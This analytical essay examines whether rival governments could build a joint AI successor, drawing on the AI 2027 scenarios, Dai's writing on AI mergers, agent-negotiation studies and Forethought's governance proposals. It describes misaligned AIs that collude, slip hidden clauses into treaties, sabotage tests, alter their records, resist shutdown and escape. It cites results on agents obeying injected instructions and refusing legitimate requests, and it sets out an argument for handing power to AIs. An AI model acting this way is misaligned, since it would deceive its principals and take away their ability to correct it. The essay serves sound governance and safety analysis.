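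Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes warm gestures between the leaders but no settlement of the chip dispute.

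MIRI sketches a gradual path to its treaty. The two countries would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would wait until after these steps to negotiate limits on training that each could verify. By late 2026 the two countries had agreed on a channel for incidents, but not on giving notice of training runs.

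## AI negotiators that bargain for themselves

Officials have conducted the US–China talks so far. In the most detailed scenarios about joint successors, AIs bargain and also design the successor, because people could not design a superintelligence without AI help. This creates an agency problem, which arises when someone acts for another person, the principal, but has different interests and knows more than the principal does.

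Dai expected a merger to reduce agency costs because the new AI would have no private interests. That reasoning holds if the merging AIs act for themselves, but if they act for governments, each government still has to worry that its own negotiator has private interests.

Suppose two governments are in a standoff and ask their AIs to draft a treaty. The scores below are invented.

| Outcome | Worth to each government | Worth to each AI |
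|---|---|---|
| The standoff continues | 5 | 4 |
| Honest treaty | 8 | 3 |
| Treaty with a hidden clause that favours the AIs | 2 | 9 |

The AIs draft the treaty with the hidden clause and present it as the honest one. Each government compares the 8 it expects from the treaty with the 5 it gets from the standoff, signs, and ends up with 2. The AIs would never draft the honest treaty, because they prefer the standoff to it.

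Joint construction doesn't prevent this. Each AI carefully checks the other's work for cheating, but neither has any reason to tell its own government about the clause.

### Three versions of Consensus-1

Consensus-1 appears in both endings of *AI 2027* and in the 2026 follow-up scenario. The endings diverge in late 2027, when the fictional American company OpenBrain finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

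In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on regardless. Agent-4 designs the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned, and in 2028 the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each then warns its own country about the other's terrifying new weapons, and both countries give their AIs a much larger role in their armed forces and factories.

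In 2029 the AIs propose to end the arms race they have encouraged. Consensus-1 will replace them both, and people believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. In fact, it merges the two AIs' own goals. It waits until its position is secure, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with AIs whose reasoning people can read. This eventually leads to Safer-4, a superintelligence that is loyal to its American overseers. China doesn't slow down, and DeepCent-2 is misaligned in this ending too. In July 2028 it secretly tells Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China and asks what Safer-4 will offer.

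Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of those resources, DeepCent-2 would let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. The AIs also write a decoy treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and they design Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Around 2030, China's own AI systems sabotage its response to mass protests, and the government falls in a bloodless coup.

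The follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), supposes that Agent-4 resists shutdown and escapes. More than a dozen governments agree to run copies of it. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, here called Deep-2, gain influence over several countries' weapons and prepare biological weapons. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, an American AI loyal to its overseers.

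Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division, but the other governments think they are signing an arms control treaty. Consensus-1 enforces both the division and the treaty. Decades later, after Elara-3 has helped overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, people settle their quarter of space.

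Three quarters of space is a lot for a side with a 10% chance of winning a war. The AI Futures Project explains that Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and would rather have a small share than risk losing everything. The Nash solution gives a rough idea of how strong this aversion would have to be. If the two misaligned AIs are treated as one side that expects 10 units out of 100 from a war, and every unit is worth the same, Elara-3's side would get 45 units if it expected nothing from a war. For its share to fall to 25, it would have to value a war at −40, which is much worse than getting no space. A loyal AI is easier to threaten because it cares about the people its rivals could kill.

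| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knew the real terms | Only the AIs | The AIs and the White House | The AIs and the highest levels of the US government |
| Who gained | Both misaligned AIs | US leaders, and DeepCent-2 to a lesser extent | Mainly Deep-2 and Agent-4 |
| Who lost | Everyone else | China's government | China's government, and humanity as a whole, which lost three quarters of space |
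| What drives the result | Neither country has a loyal AI or a way to find out | Only the United States has a loyal AI, and it is stronger | The misaligned AIs can threaten mass death, and the loyal AI wants to prevent it |

Consensus-1 works in all three stories, although in the follow-up the AIs aren't entirely sure that it will. It carries out the deal its designers made, and the harm comes from who they were working for. If DeepCent-2 had been loyal to China in the slowdown ending, the decoy could have been the real treaty.

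These stories show how a deal between AIs could betray people, but they don't show how likely that is. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such capable AIs to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The three cases also aren't independent, because the follow-up took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. The follow-up's author had tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The author also had the deal hold partly because that was easier to model than its collapse. Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, found the follow-up's events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but noted that similar ones often come up in the group's role-playing exercises.

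### Why a correctable AI may be left out

Loyal AIs may also have trouble joining a merger, a problem Dai raised in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. People must be able to correct a corrigible AI's successors too, and a merged agent would be one of those successors.

Suppose A's AI is corrigible, B's is not, and they consider merging with equal weights. If A's overseers can still retrain the merged agent, they could later raise A's weight from 0.5 to 1, so B's AI will refuse. If they can't retrain it, A's AI has helped create a successor that its overseers can't correct, which a corrigible AI is supposed to avoid. Two corrigible AIs with different overseers have a similar problem, although their overseers could agree that every change needs both sides' approval.

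AIs that nobody can correct don't face this obstacle. If merging makes them much stronger, competition will favour them. Dai concluded that anyone who wants to make safe AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs, and gave this as a reason for pessimism about some approaches to safety.

In the follow-up scenario, Chinese hackers steal a copy of Agent-4, and it and the Chinese AI secretly combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation that is far more capable than the Chinese AI was alone. An AI that had to ask permission couldn't have done this, and the AI Futures Project lists the freedom to act without approval as one of the main advantages of misaligned AIs.

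But people can also pool computing power by merging their companies, without combining any AI's goals. In the same story, two American companies merge, with the smaller one's shareholders getting 40% of the new firm, and choose one of their AIs as its main model. The US government later adds most of OpenBrain's computing power, and Elara-3 overtakes its rivals. Dai's argument is therefore strongest once AIs control their own resources. While people own most of the chips, an AI may gain more from winning their trust than from being able to merge with other AIs.

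Overseers can also authorise a successor that they won't be able to correct. The White House does this in the slowdown ending when it approves Consensus-1. A corrigible AI can help build such an agent if its overseers tell it to, but they have to decide whether the deal is worth losing their power to correct mistakes. A treaty-bound agent makes the choice easier, because it needs to resist correction only on the agreed terms.

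### Keeping people in charge of the terms

People could insist on ratifying the deal. Governments do so in all three scenarios, but most of them approve a text that leaves out the real terms. It would help more if people wrote the treaty and set any weights themselves before they asked AIs to design the successor. The AIs then couldn't change the shares during negotiations, and would have to hide any changes in the successor itself.

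AIs might influence what human negotiators ask for. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, AIs steer both sides at the summit. The American delegates hear Safer-4's advice through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

Older AIs that people already trust could check the newer ones. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 was already in charge of security at those data centres, so it may have sabotaged the tests. To prevent this, China would have needed to keep the older models on machines that DeepCent-2 couldn't reach.

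Isolation works better when OpenBrain investigates Agent-4. Researchers take saved copies of the model from different weeks, isolate them from each other, and ask them the same questions about its research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but contradict each other when asked for details. A government could question isolated copies of its negotiator about a treaty in the same way. This would be less useful against a superintelligence that had prepared a consistent story in advance, and the general limits of auditing would still apply.

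Each side could also test the other's AI, since a rival has a strong incentive to find faults. The US government tries a version of this in the follow-up by having Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other. They run hundreds of tests in a week, but Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it draws attention to Elara-3's most suspicious behaviour. The results are ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned.

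Those two AIs belong to companies in the same country. A country testing a rival's AI needs access that the rival may not want to give. In the slowdown ending, China suspects a trick and won't let the Americans examine DeepCent-2 directly. A country that finds its rival's AI is disloyal may also prefer to keep quiet. The White House knows that DeepCent-2 has betrayed China, but it stands to gain most of space from the secret deal, so it has little reason to reveal the betrayal. Testing each other's AIs would work best before those AIs have anything to offer a rival.

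### How faithfully AI agents negotiate today

AI agents already negotiate small deals for people, and researchers have begun to measure how well they do it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in an online marketplace in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend and instructions based on a short interview with the employee it represented, and nobody had to approve the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

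Anthropic ran the same market three more times as an experiment. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

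The people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its results.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices sent agents to trade books after a five-minute chat about their tastes. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. A government would brief its negotiator for longer, but its goals are much harder to describe than a taste in books.

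In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on disputes over bills, refunds, sales and similar matters. A simulated person gave each model a limit, private facts and rules about when to ask permission. The opponent followed a fixed program that offered exactly the model's limit if the model revealed it. A model succeeded if it reached an acceptable deal, or walked away when none existed, without going past the limit, exceeding its authority or giving away secrets.

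The models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple program written by someone who knew how the tests worked scored 92%. Across all the models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach of duty. In one dispute, the most successful model asked an internet company for a $165 credit but mentioned that its client would settle for $145, and the client got $145.

Models also followed instructions hidden in the opponent's messages in 5% to 57% of the tests that included them. This would be a serious weakness in an AI representing a state, because a rival could take control of it during talks. Liu left out the leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where possible, so the best AIs of late 2026 would probably do better.

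Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models. Nine failed in less than 20% of cases, with a mix of leaked secrets and refused requests. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests, some of which came from the person they represented. A prompt with seven rules about loyalty and additional training of smaller models each reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. A negotiator that guards every secret may also fail to reach deals its government wants.

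*Loyal Agents* (2026) offers a larger set of 10,298 test cases, covering both information that opponents can exploit and attempts to manipulate an agent's decisions. All these tests check whether agents represent people badly through carelessness, gullibility or too much caution. They don't show whether an agent would secretly bargain for its own goals, as DeepCent-2 does. But they do show that people can be satisfied with a deal that served them poorly, which is why the governments in the scenarios sign.

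Experiments on groups of agents come closer to the scenarios. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage, and failures to coordinate among Claude agents. It notes that agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) compared giving each simulated user in a group a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on four kinds of everyday task, including sharing a budget and placing a group food order. The group did worse with separate agents on all four. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when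 the agents shared a budget.

These results give some support to the idea of a joint successor, because a single agent avoided problems that separate agents created for each other. But the users were dividing a budget or ordering dinner, so they had no reason to fear what that agent might do with its position.

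## Whether the merged agent becomes a permanent ruler

Two rival governments might build a merged agent so that neither has to live under the other, but they would have plenty of reason to fear that it would rule both of them permanently. An agent strong enough to hold both governments to a pause would have no rival left. If its designers also made it ignore later orders and resist retraining, nobody could correct or remove it. A bargain that a few negotiators reached in a few months would then bind everyone for as long as the agent lasted, including people who never agreed to it.

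Dai expected AIs to arrive at something similar by choice, merging repeatedly until only one remained. Dai called the result a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In the message, Dai treats this as a way to get the most out of cooperation and doesn't discuss what happens if the singleton's goals turn out to be a mistake.

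According to *what is lock in*, the physicist Jess Riedel uses the same term, "singleton", to define lock-in. Riedel counts values as locked in when a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, has values that don't change over time. A merged agent with stable goals fits that definition as soon as the handover is complete. It fits even if its weights shift with the evidence, because the parties fix the formula for shifting them at the start.

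### How a founding bargain could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises how this could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025):

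1. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution, for example by making every military and police AI obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. As the working AIs learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still keep to their first goals.

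MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, as long as each could verify that all military and police AIs in both countries followed it.

Copies make accidental loss very unlikely. If each of ten copies had a 1% chance of being lost in any given century, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be one in $10^{20}$. Copies would not protect against a flaw in the design, since every copy would share it.

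The reloading step would also reassure rivals who worry that their agent's goals will drift. But each time the agent reloaded its original instructions, it would restore any mistakes its founders had made in them.

Institutions have usually changed because rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, subjects rebelled, or foreigners invaded. MacAskill expects AI to weaken all of these pressures, and a world government would face no foreign invaders. This shows that lock-in may become feasible, not that it will happen. The procedure requires developers to solve alignment first, and people in power would have to want their own values frozen. MacAskill thinks some probably would, since rulers have so often tried to stay in power.

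### What the agent decides, who can amend it and who could stop it

How much a joint successor rules depends on how broad its mandate is, who can change its terms, and whether anyone else keeps enough force to resist it. The designs differ considerably on these points.

A merged agent has the widest mandate. A treaty-bound agent's mandate is formally narrower, but enforcing a ban on secretly building a stronger AI may require it to monitor every data centre and chip factory on Earth, including those in countries that never signed the treaty.

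A third possibility is an AI that answers to a joint human body, such as a council of member states. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, in which a top American lab would merge with a top Chinese one to build a shared base model. Each country would get its own version, adapted to its politics and values, and roughly half of the computing power for running the two versions.

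| Design | What the AI decides | Who can amend its terms | Who else keeps force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged agent | Anything its combined goals cover | Nobody, unless the contract provides for it | Nobody after a full handover |
| Treaty-bound agent | Whatever enforcing the treaty requires | Nobody, unless the treaty has an amendment clause | Nobody able to defeat it on the treaty's subject |
| AI under a joint human body | Whatever the body delegates | The body, by its voting rules | Members that keep troops, chips or off-switches |
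| Joint lab with two national versions | Whatever each country asks of its own version | Each country, for its own version | Both countries |

Goldstein and Salib want to preserve the balance of power, so the joint lab they propose does not create a ruler. It also can't enforce a pause. They reject AI disarmament because it would mean giving up cures, inventions and wealth. Either country could still build a better model in secret, so the plan works only while the joint lab stays ahead of everyone else.

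The last column of the table can vary with the share of chips the two sides replace. In the earlier model of the handover, each side starts with one unit of military power. If both replace a quarter of their chips and then stop, the successor has 0.5 units and each side keeps 0.75. If A then breaks the deal alone, it has 0.75 units against a combined 1.25 for B and the successor. If A and B turn on the successor together, they have 1.5 against its 0.5. An agent can therefore restrain either founder, with the other's help, and still be too weak to rule them both. If the founders had replaced 90% of their chips, they would have only 0.2 units between them against the successor's 1.8.

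Stopping at a quarter has serious drawbacks. It leaves each side with enough old chips to do secret research and makes a surprise attack harder to deter. A superintelligence with half a unit of power might also do far more than the model allows for, such as turn A and B against each other. Still, the claim that anything able to restrain both founders must be able to dominate them is too strong, although it holds if the agent has to work alone.

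### Why an exit for both can become an exit for one

Any procedure for amending the treaty's terms gives somebody a way around them. Suppose A and B can amend the treaty whenever both agree. A then threatens B in a way the treaty doesn't cover, such as by blackmailing its leaders, and B agrees to an amendment that frees A from the pause. If the agent accepts B's consent at face value, A has escaped. If the agent may reject consent that it considers forced, it can veto changes to its own terms.

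Ordinary treaties accept this risk. In *Terminating Treaties*, Helfer compares drafting exit clauses to talking about divorce before a wedding, and finds these clauses at the end of most international agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, but any member may leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

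A state that leaves that convention still has its army and ministries, while a state that leaves a joint successor has data centres whose chips run only the successor. Its right to leave means little unless the agent has to give something back, but whatever is enough for A to defend itself may also be enough to attack.

The contract could soften this by restoring both sides at once whenever either gives notice. A would then return to the race it started from. Under the earlier payoffs, A would leave only if it thought its chance of winning was above 75%, which is when B most needs the deal to hold.

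If a deal has an expiry date, nobody has to leave it. Moorhouse's paper for Forethought gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. Its signatories didn't know how much the continent's resources would be worth, and Moorhouse suggests that the review may have made the treaty possible. An early deal on AI could likewise cover only the resources that might be useful within about 20 years. The known weakness is a race for position before the deal expires. If both sides expect that race, they may start it early enough to unravel the original deal.

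Expiry also depends on whoever holds power giving it up on time. Forethought's essay describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, and then those 20 to secure another 40. If the terms keep doubling, the first three last 70 years in total and the first ten last more than 10,000.

A merged agent would have a motive to stay in power, because a replacement with different goals would serve its current goals poorly. A treaty-bound agent that has to stop on a set date has less of a motive, although its makers would have to get that instruction exactly right. In either case, an end date protects the founders only if someone other than the agent can enforce it.

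### An AI that answers to a council

MacAskill's design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) keeps people in charge. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

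China could join the project, but not as a founder, because MacAskill presumes that the United States wouldn't accept that. The project is therefore a pact among allies and would not by itself settle a contest between rivals. Its voting rules are still specific enough to show how hard it is to let members change a powerful AI's terms without letting one member control them.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train their own frontier models, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including amending the treaty and setting limits on the AI's own constitution, would need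 two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The United States and the other eight founders would together have 67% of the votes, just over the required two thirds. Nothing could pass without the United States, since everyone else together has 48%. The design doesn't specify whether non-voting shares count towards the total. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would still need five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that condition. MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong and published them for others to criticise.

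Stricter rules have the opposite problem of making change too difficult. Amending the United Nations Charter requires the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, which has made formal amendment nearly impossible, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Giving each founder a veto protects it from the others, but also lets the founders keep their privileges over everyone else's objections.

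A council that oversees the AI may itself become the ruler. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, points out that someone has to decide what the first AGI's constitution says and settle any unclear cases. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the board might soon be able to disarm every other military power. It would then be a world government, whether or not anyone had planned one.

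MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the first arrangement to be explicitly temporary. The draft treaty sets the deadline for a permanent arrangement at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. That would give its members time to think, with AI's help, about a problem nobody knows how to solve yet. But an interim board that controlled superintelligence would be ideally placed to reach lock-in escape velocity.

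They also want each country's share of the votes fixed. Otherwise a country could take over by creating citizens, because digital people might be very easy to copy. Suppose two countries start with equal populations, and one doubles its population every year for ten years. With one vote per person, it would end up with 99.9% of the votes. With fixed shares, each of its citizens would have less than a thousandth of the influence of a citizen in the other country. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge this tension but don't resolve it.

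### Switches that stop the agent

The Forethought design supplements votes with physical and technical controls. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and give each founder a part. Two thirds of the founders would then have to agree before the model could run. These measures are mainly meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI.

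The risk of blackmail in unrelated disputes grows with the number of people who hold a switch. Suppose any of the nine founders could use the switch alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so for a bad reason. The chance that at least one did would be about 17% a year. If using the switch required three founders, and they acted independently, the chance would fall below 0.1%. But then two founders who saw a coup coming couldn't use the switch without a third.

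Two rivals have no such middle ground. If either one can switch the agent off alone, either can end the pause at will. If both have to agree, one rival can't switch the agent off when the other has secretly captured it.

The effect of the switch matters as much as who holds it. If switching the agent off returned the chips to their owners, the side better prepared for the shutdown would gain. If it destroyed the chips on both sides, neither would gain much from using it except escape from the agent. Moorhouse describes a similar logic in the treaty that limited missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would be tempted to strike. Of these remedies, a mutual switch of this kind is probably the best answer to the guardian problem. But it would have to work against a superintelligence that might not want anyone to use it, and it would end the pause for any side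 with hidden chips.

### Voiding a bad deal, or leaving it to wiser successors

Founders may also regret a deal that worked as they intended. Moorhouse considers several guardrails, mostly for private individuals. Only people who could show that they understood a deal might be allowed to sign it. A cap might stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The rules might cover who owns those resources but not how they are used.

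The case for such protection comes from Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little money. A small group of insiders became extremely rich.

A cap also applies well to states. If A and B let a joint successor govern only a tenth of space resources, they lose only that tenth if its design is flawed. A cap is less useful for a pause on decisive weapons, because a treaty that covered a tenth of them would protect nobody.

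Moorhouse also suggests that the parties could let a future AI they agree on void the deal if signing it was unwise given what they knew at the time. This condition is meant to exclude ordinary regret, just as an insurer can't cancel a policy because the house burned down. In practice, the losing side would always say that its original reasoning had been flawed. The AI that judged this claim would have power over the guardian, so the parties would have to worry about who controlled that AI instead.

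Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further in a comment on Forethought's essay, suggesting that if the parties trust some future judge to decide when a deal should lapse, they could trust it with the whole deal and write down only general principles for it to interpret. He suspects that wise deals would look quite different from the ones Moorhouse outlines.

An interpreter that grows wiser can correct the founders' errors, unlike an original copy reloaded to explain what they meant. But A gave up its weapons for terms that it understood. If the interpreter later decides that fairness requires giving most of space to B, A can't tell whether that decision reflects wisdom or a hidden loyalty to B. Principles are probably better suited to dividing distant resources, where mistakes take a long time to matter, than to banning weapons that could win a war in a week.

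### People with no seat at the founding

The remedies so far protect founders from each other but leave everyone else dependent on what the founders choose to offer. Under Forethought's design, countries that agree not to train frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, part of the project's profits, and promises to respect their sovereignty and give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries that refuse would be shut out of AI-related trade.

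Half of the 10% of equity set aside for countries in good standing is divided equally among them, and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would get about 0.08% of all equity. MacAskill calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's people but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

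*AGI and World Government* argues against including everyone partly on numerical grounds. Moving from one dictator to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

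The first argument is about variety of opinion, and it may be right that the first people included supply most of that variety. But it gives the billions of people left out no reason to trust those who are included. They would face the commitment problem, because they would be accepting promises from a power that nobody could later force to keep them.

The United Nations is a discouraging precedent. In 1945, smaller countries objected fiercely to the great powers' veto. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* reports that a compromise kept the negotiations together, in which the great powers promised to revisit the Charter, but they never kept that promise. Van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter* tentatively finds that the veto was close to inevitable. If so, the founders of a jointly built agent will probably demand something like it.

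Countries that gained independence later treated the UN as a place to fight for changes to the system they had inherited, according to Verfassungsblog's *Remaking the United Nations* (2026). They could do that because the UN had no power to stop them from organising, but a joint successor might have that power.

Outsiders have some leverage before the handover because they could steal the AI's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar give this as a reason to offer outsiders generous terms. By the same logic, those who can't threaten anything get nothing from the bargaining. They include future generations, animals and any digital minds that turn out to be conscious, which together may make up most of the beings the agent will affect. Neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent them.

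Another proposal from Forethought would give more countries a say. When AI crossed certain thresholds of ability, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call a convention of nations to draft treaties. According to the proposal's summary, it is unclear whether enforcement would work. A month is also very little time for countries that didn't help develop the technology to decide what they want.

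### One agent or two camps

These difficulties might be a reason to keep A and B as separate powers permanently, but the exchange under Forethought's essay on early deals describes drawbacks to both separation and merger. OscarD, who proposed the joint American and Chinese superintelligence, worries that two camps in space could lead to war, threats and wasteful competition, with each side using up resources to claim more before the other does. Moral compromises should also be easier for one agent that weighs several views than for two agents that have to bargain.

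Will Aldred adds that a single agent would do better against aliens if military power grows faster than the resources behind it. If power grows with the square of resources, two camps with 50 units of resources each have 2,500 units of power each, or 5,000 in total, while one agent with 100 units of resources has 10,000. Aldred thinks it more likely than not that power will grow faster than resources in the distant future.

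Moorhouse worries more about a single ruler that imposes narrow values on people who have nowhere else to go. Even two systems would let people compare results, compete in healthy ways and trade across moral differences. Committing everyone to one set of values is risky if nobody yet knows which values are right.

Two camps would have to keep the peace without a guardian. Moorhouse suggests that they could grow in proportion and answer every small violation with a measured response. The payoff table from the AI race shows when this could work. Suppose a side that cheats has a chance $w$ of winning permanently and getting 4 in every later round. If it fails, it gets 4 once, and then both sides race for 1 each from then on. Keeping the deal is worth 3 per round. If $d$ is how much each side values the next round compared with this one, neither gains by cheating as long as

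$$d(1-w) \ge \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With $d$ at 0.95, peace holds as long as a single act of cheating has less than about a 65% chance of being decisive. Peace is easier to sustain here than in the gunslingers' case because cheating once doesn't always decide the outcome. The result assumes that each side sees violations promptly, and Moorhouse concedes that a decisive technology might be easy to develop in secret.

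Division doesn't guarantee an open future either. Forethought's essay on path-dependence considers a world in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely, so each camp could lock in its values within its borders. If attacking is easier, the camps may not last. The kind of pluralism Moorhouse wants requires secure borders that people and ideas can still cross.

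A joint successor could try to provide this by policing the borders and letting each camp govern itself. That is another argument for a treaty-bound agent over a merged one. OscarD's version would keep the variety inside one mind, as seats in its moral parliament. A dissatisfied member could vote but couldn't leave and show that another way of living works better.

### The case for letting AI rule

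Some people would welcome the guardian. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually pass most high-stakes decisions to AIs that keep examining their own values. Such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage very rapid change. Every past society made terrible moral errors, so ours is probably making some too, and people rarely change their behaviour when someone points out such errors.

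The handover would come only after strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden aims, held coherent values, were good at philosophy and had managed lower-stakes responsibilities well, such as running a company. Bentham's Bulldog then replies to several worries:

- **Power grabs.** Governments could require AIs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out, with outside investigators watching for collusion.
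- **Disenfranchisement.** Most future minds may be digital, and human rule could deny them any say. People could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what happened further away.
- **Lock-in.** The AIs should want to keep revising their values, and an early handover should include a legal process for taking power back.
- **Human vetoes.** Giving people a veto over a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner overrule the world's best chess player.

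The chess comparison is weaker than it looks because anyone can see who won a chess game, but there is no similar way to tell whether an AI's unfamiliar moral conclusion is wise or corrupt. Requiring several AIs to agree is a better safeguard, although China would be unlikely to accept a panel built entirely by American-owned companies, and AIs with similar training may make the same mistakes.

The argument also depends heavily on a guess about how much is at stake. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that a compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of an ideal future, and that a future nobody steered would achieve less than 10% of that. If the ideal is worth 100, the unsteered future is worth less than 1. Handing over power would then be worthwhile with about a 1% chance of success, if success produced the ideal and failure produced nothing of value. If failure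 were as bad as success is good, the required chance would be just over 50%. Most of the disagreement about handing over power is therefore about how bad a mistaken ruler would be, and how likely people are to do well without one.

A reflective agent would at least not preserve its founders' bargain for ever, since it could conclude that the bargain was wrong. This ability to change its mind also makes it a poor commitment device. Suppose A and B disarm in return for a permanent ban on some weapon, and a century later the agent decides that the ban was a moral error. If it is free to act on that conclusion, the ban ends without either party's consent. If A and B exempt the ban from the agent's reflection, they again have a rule that nobody can correct.
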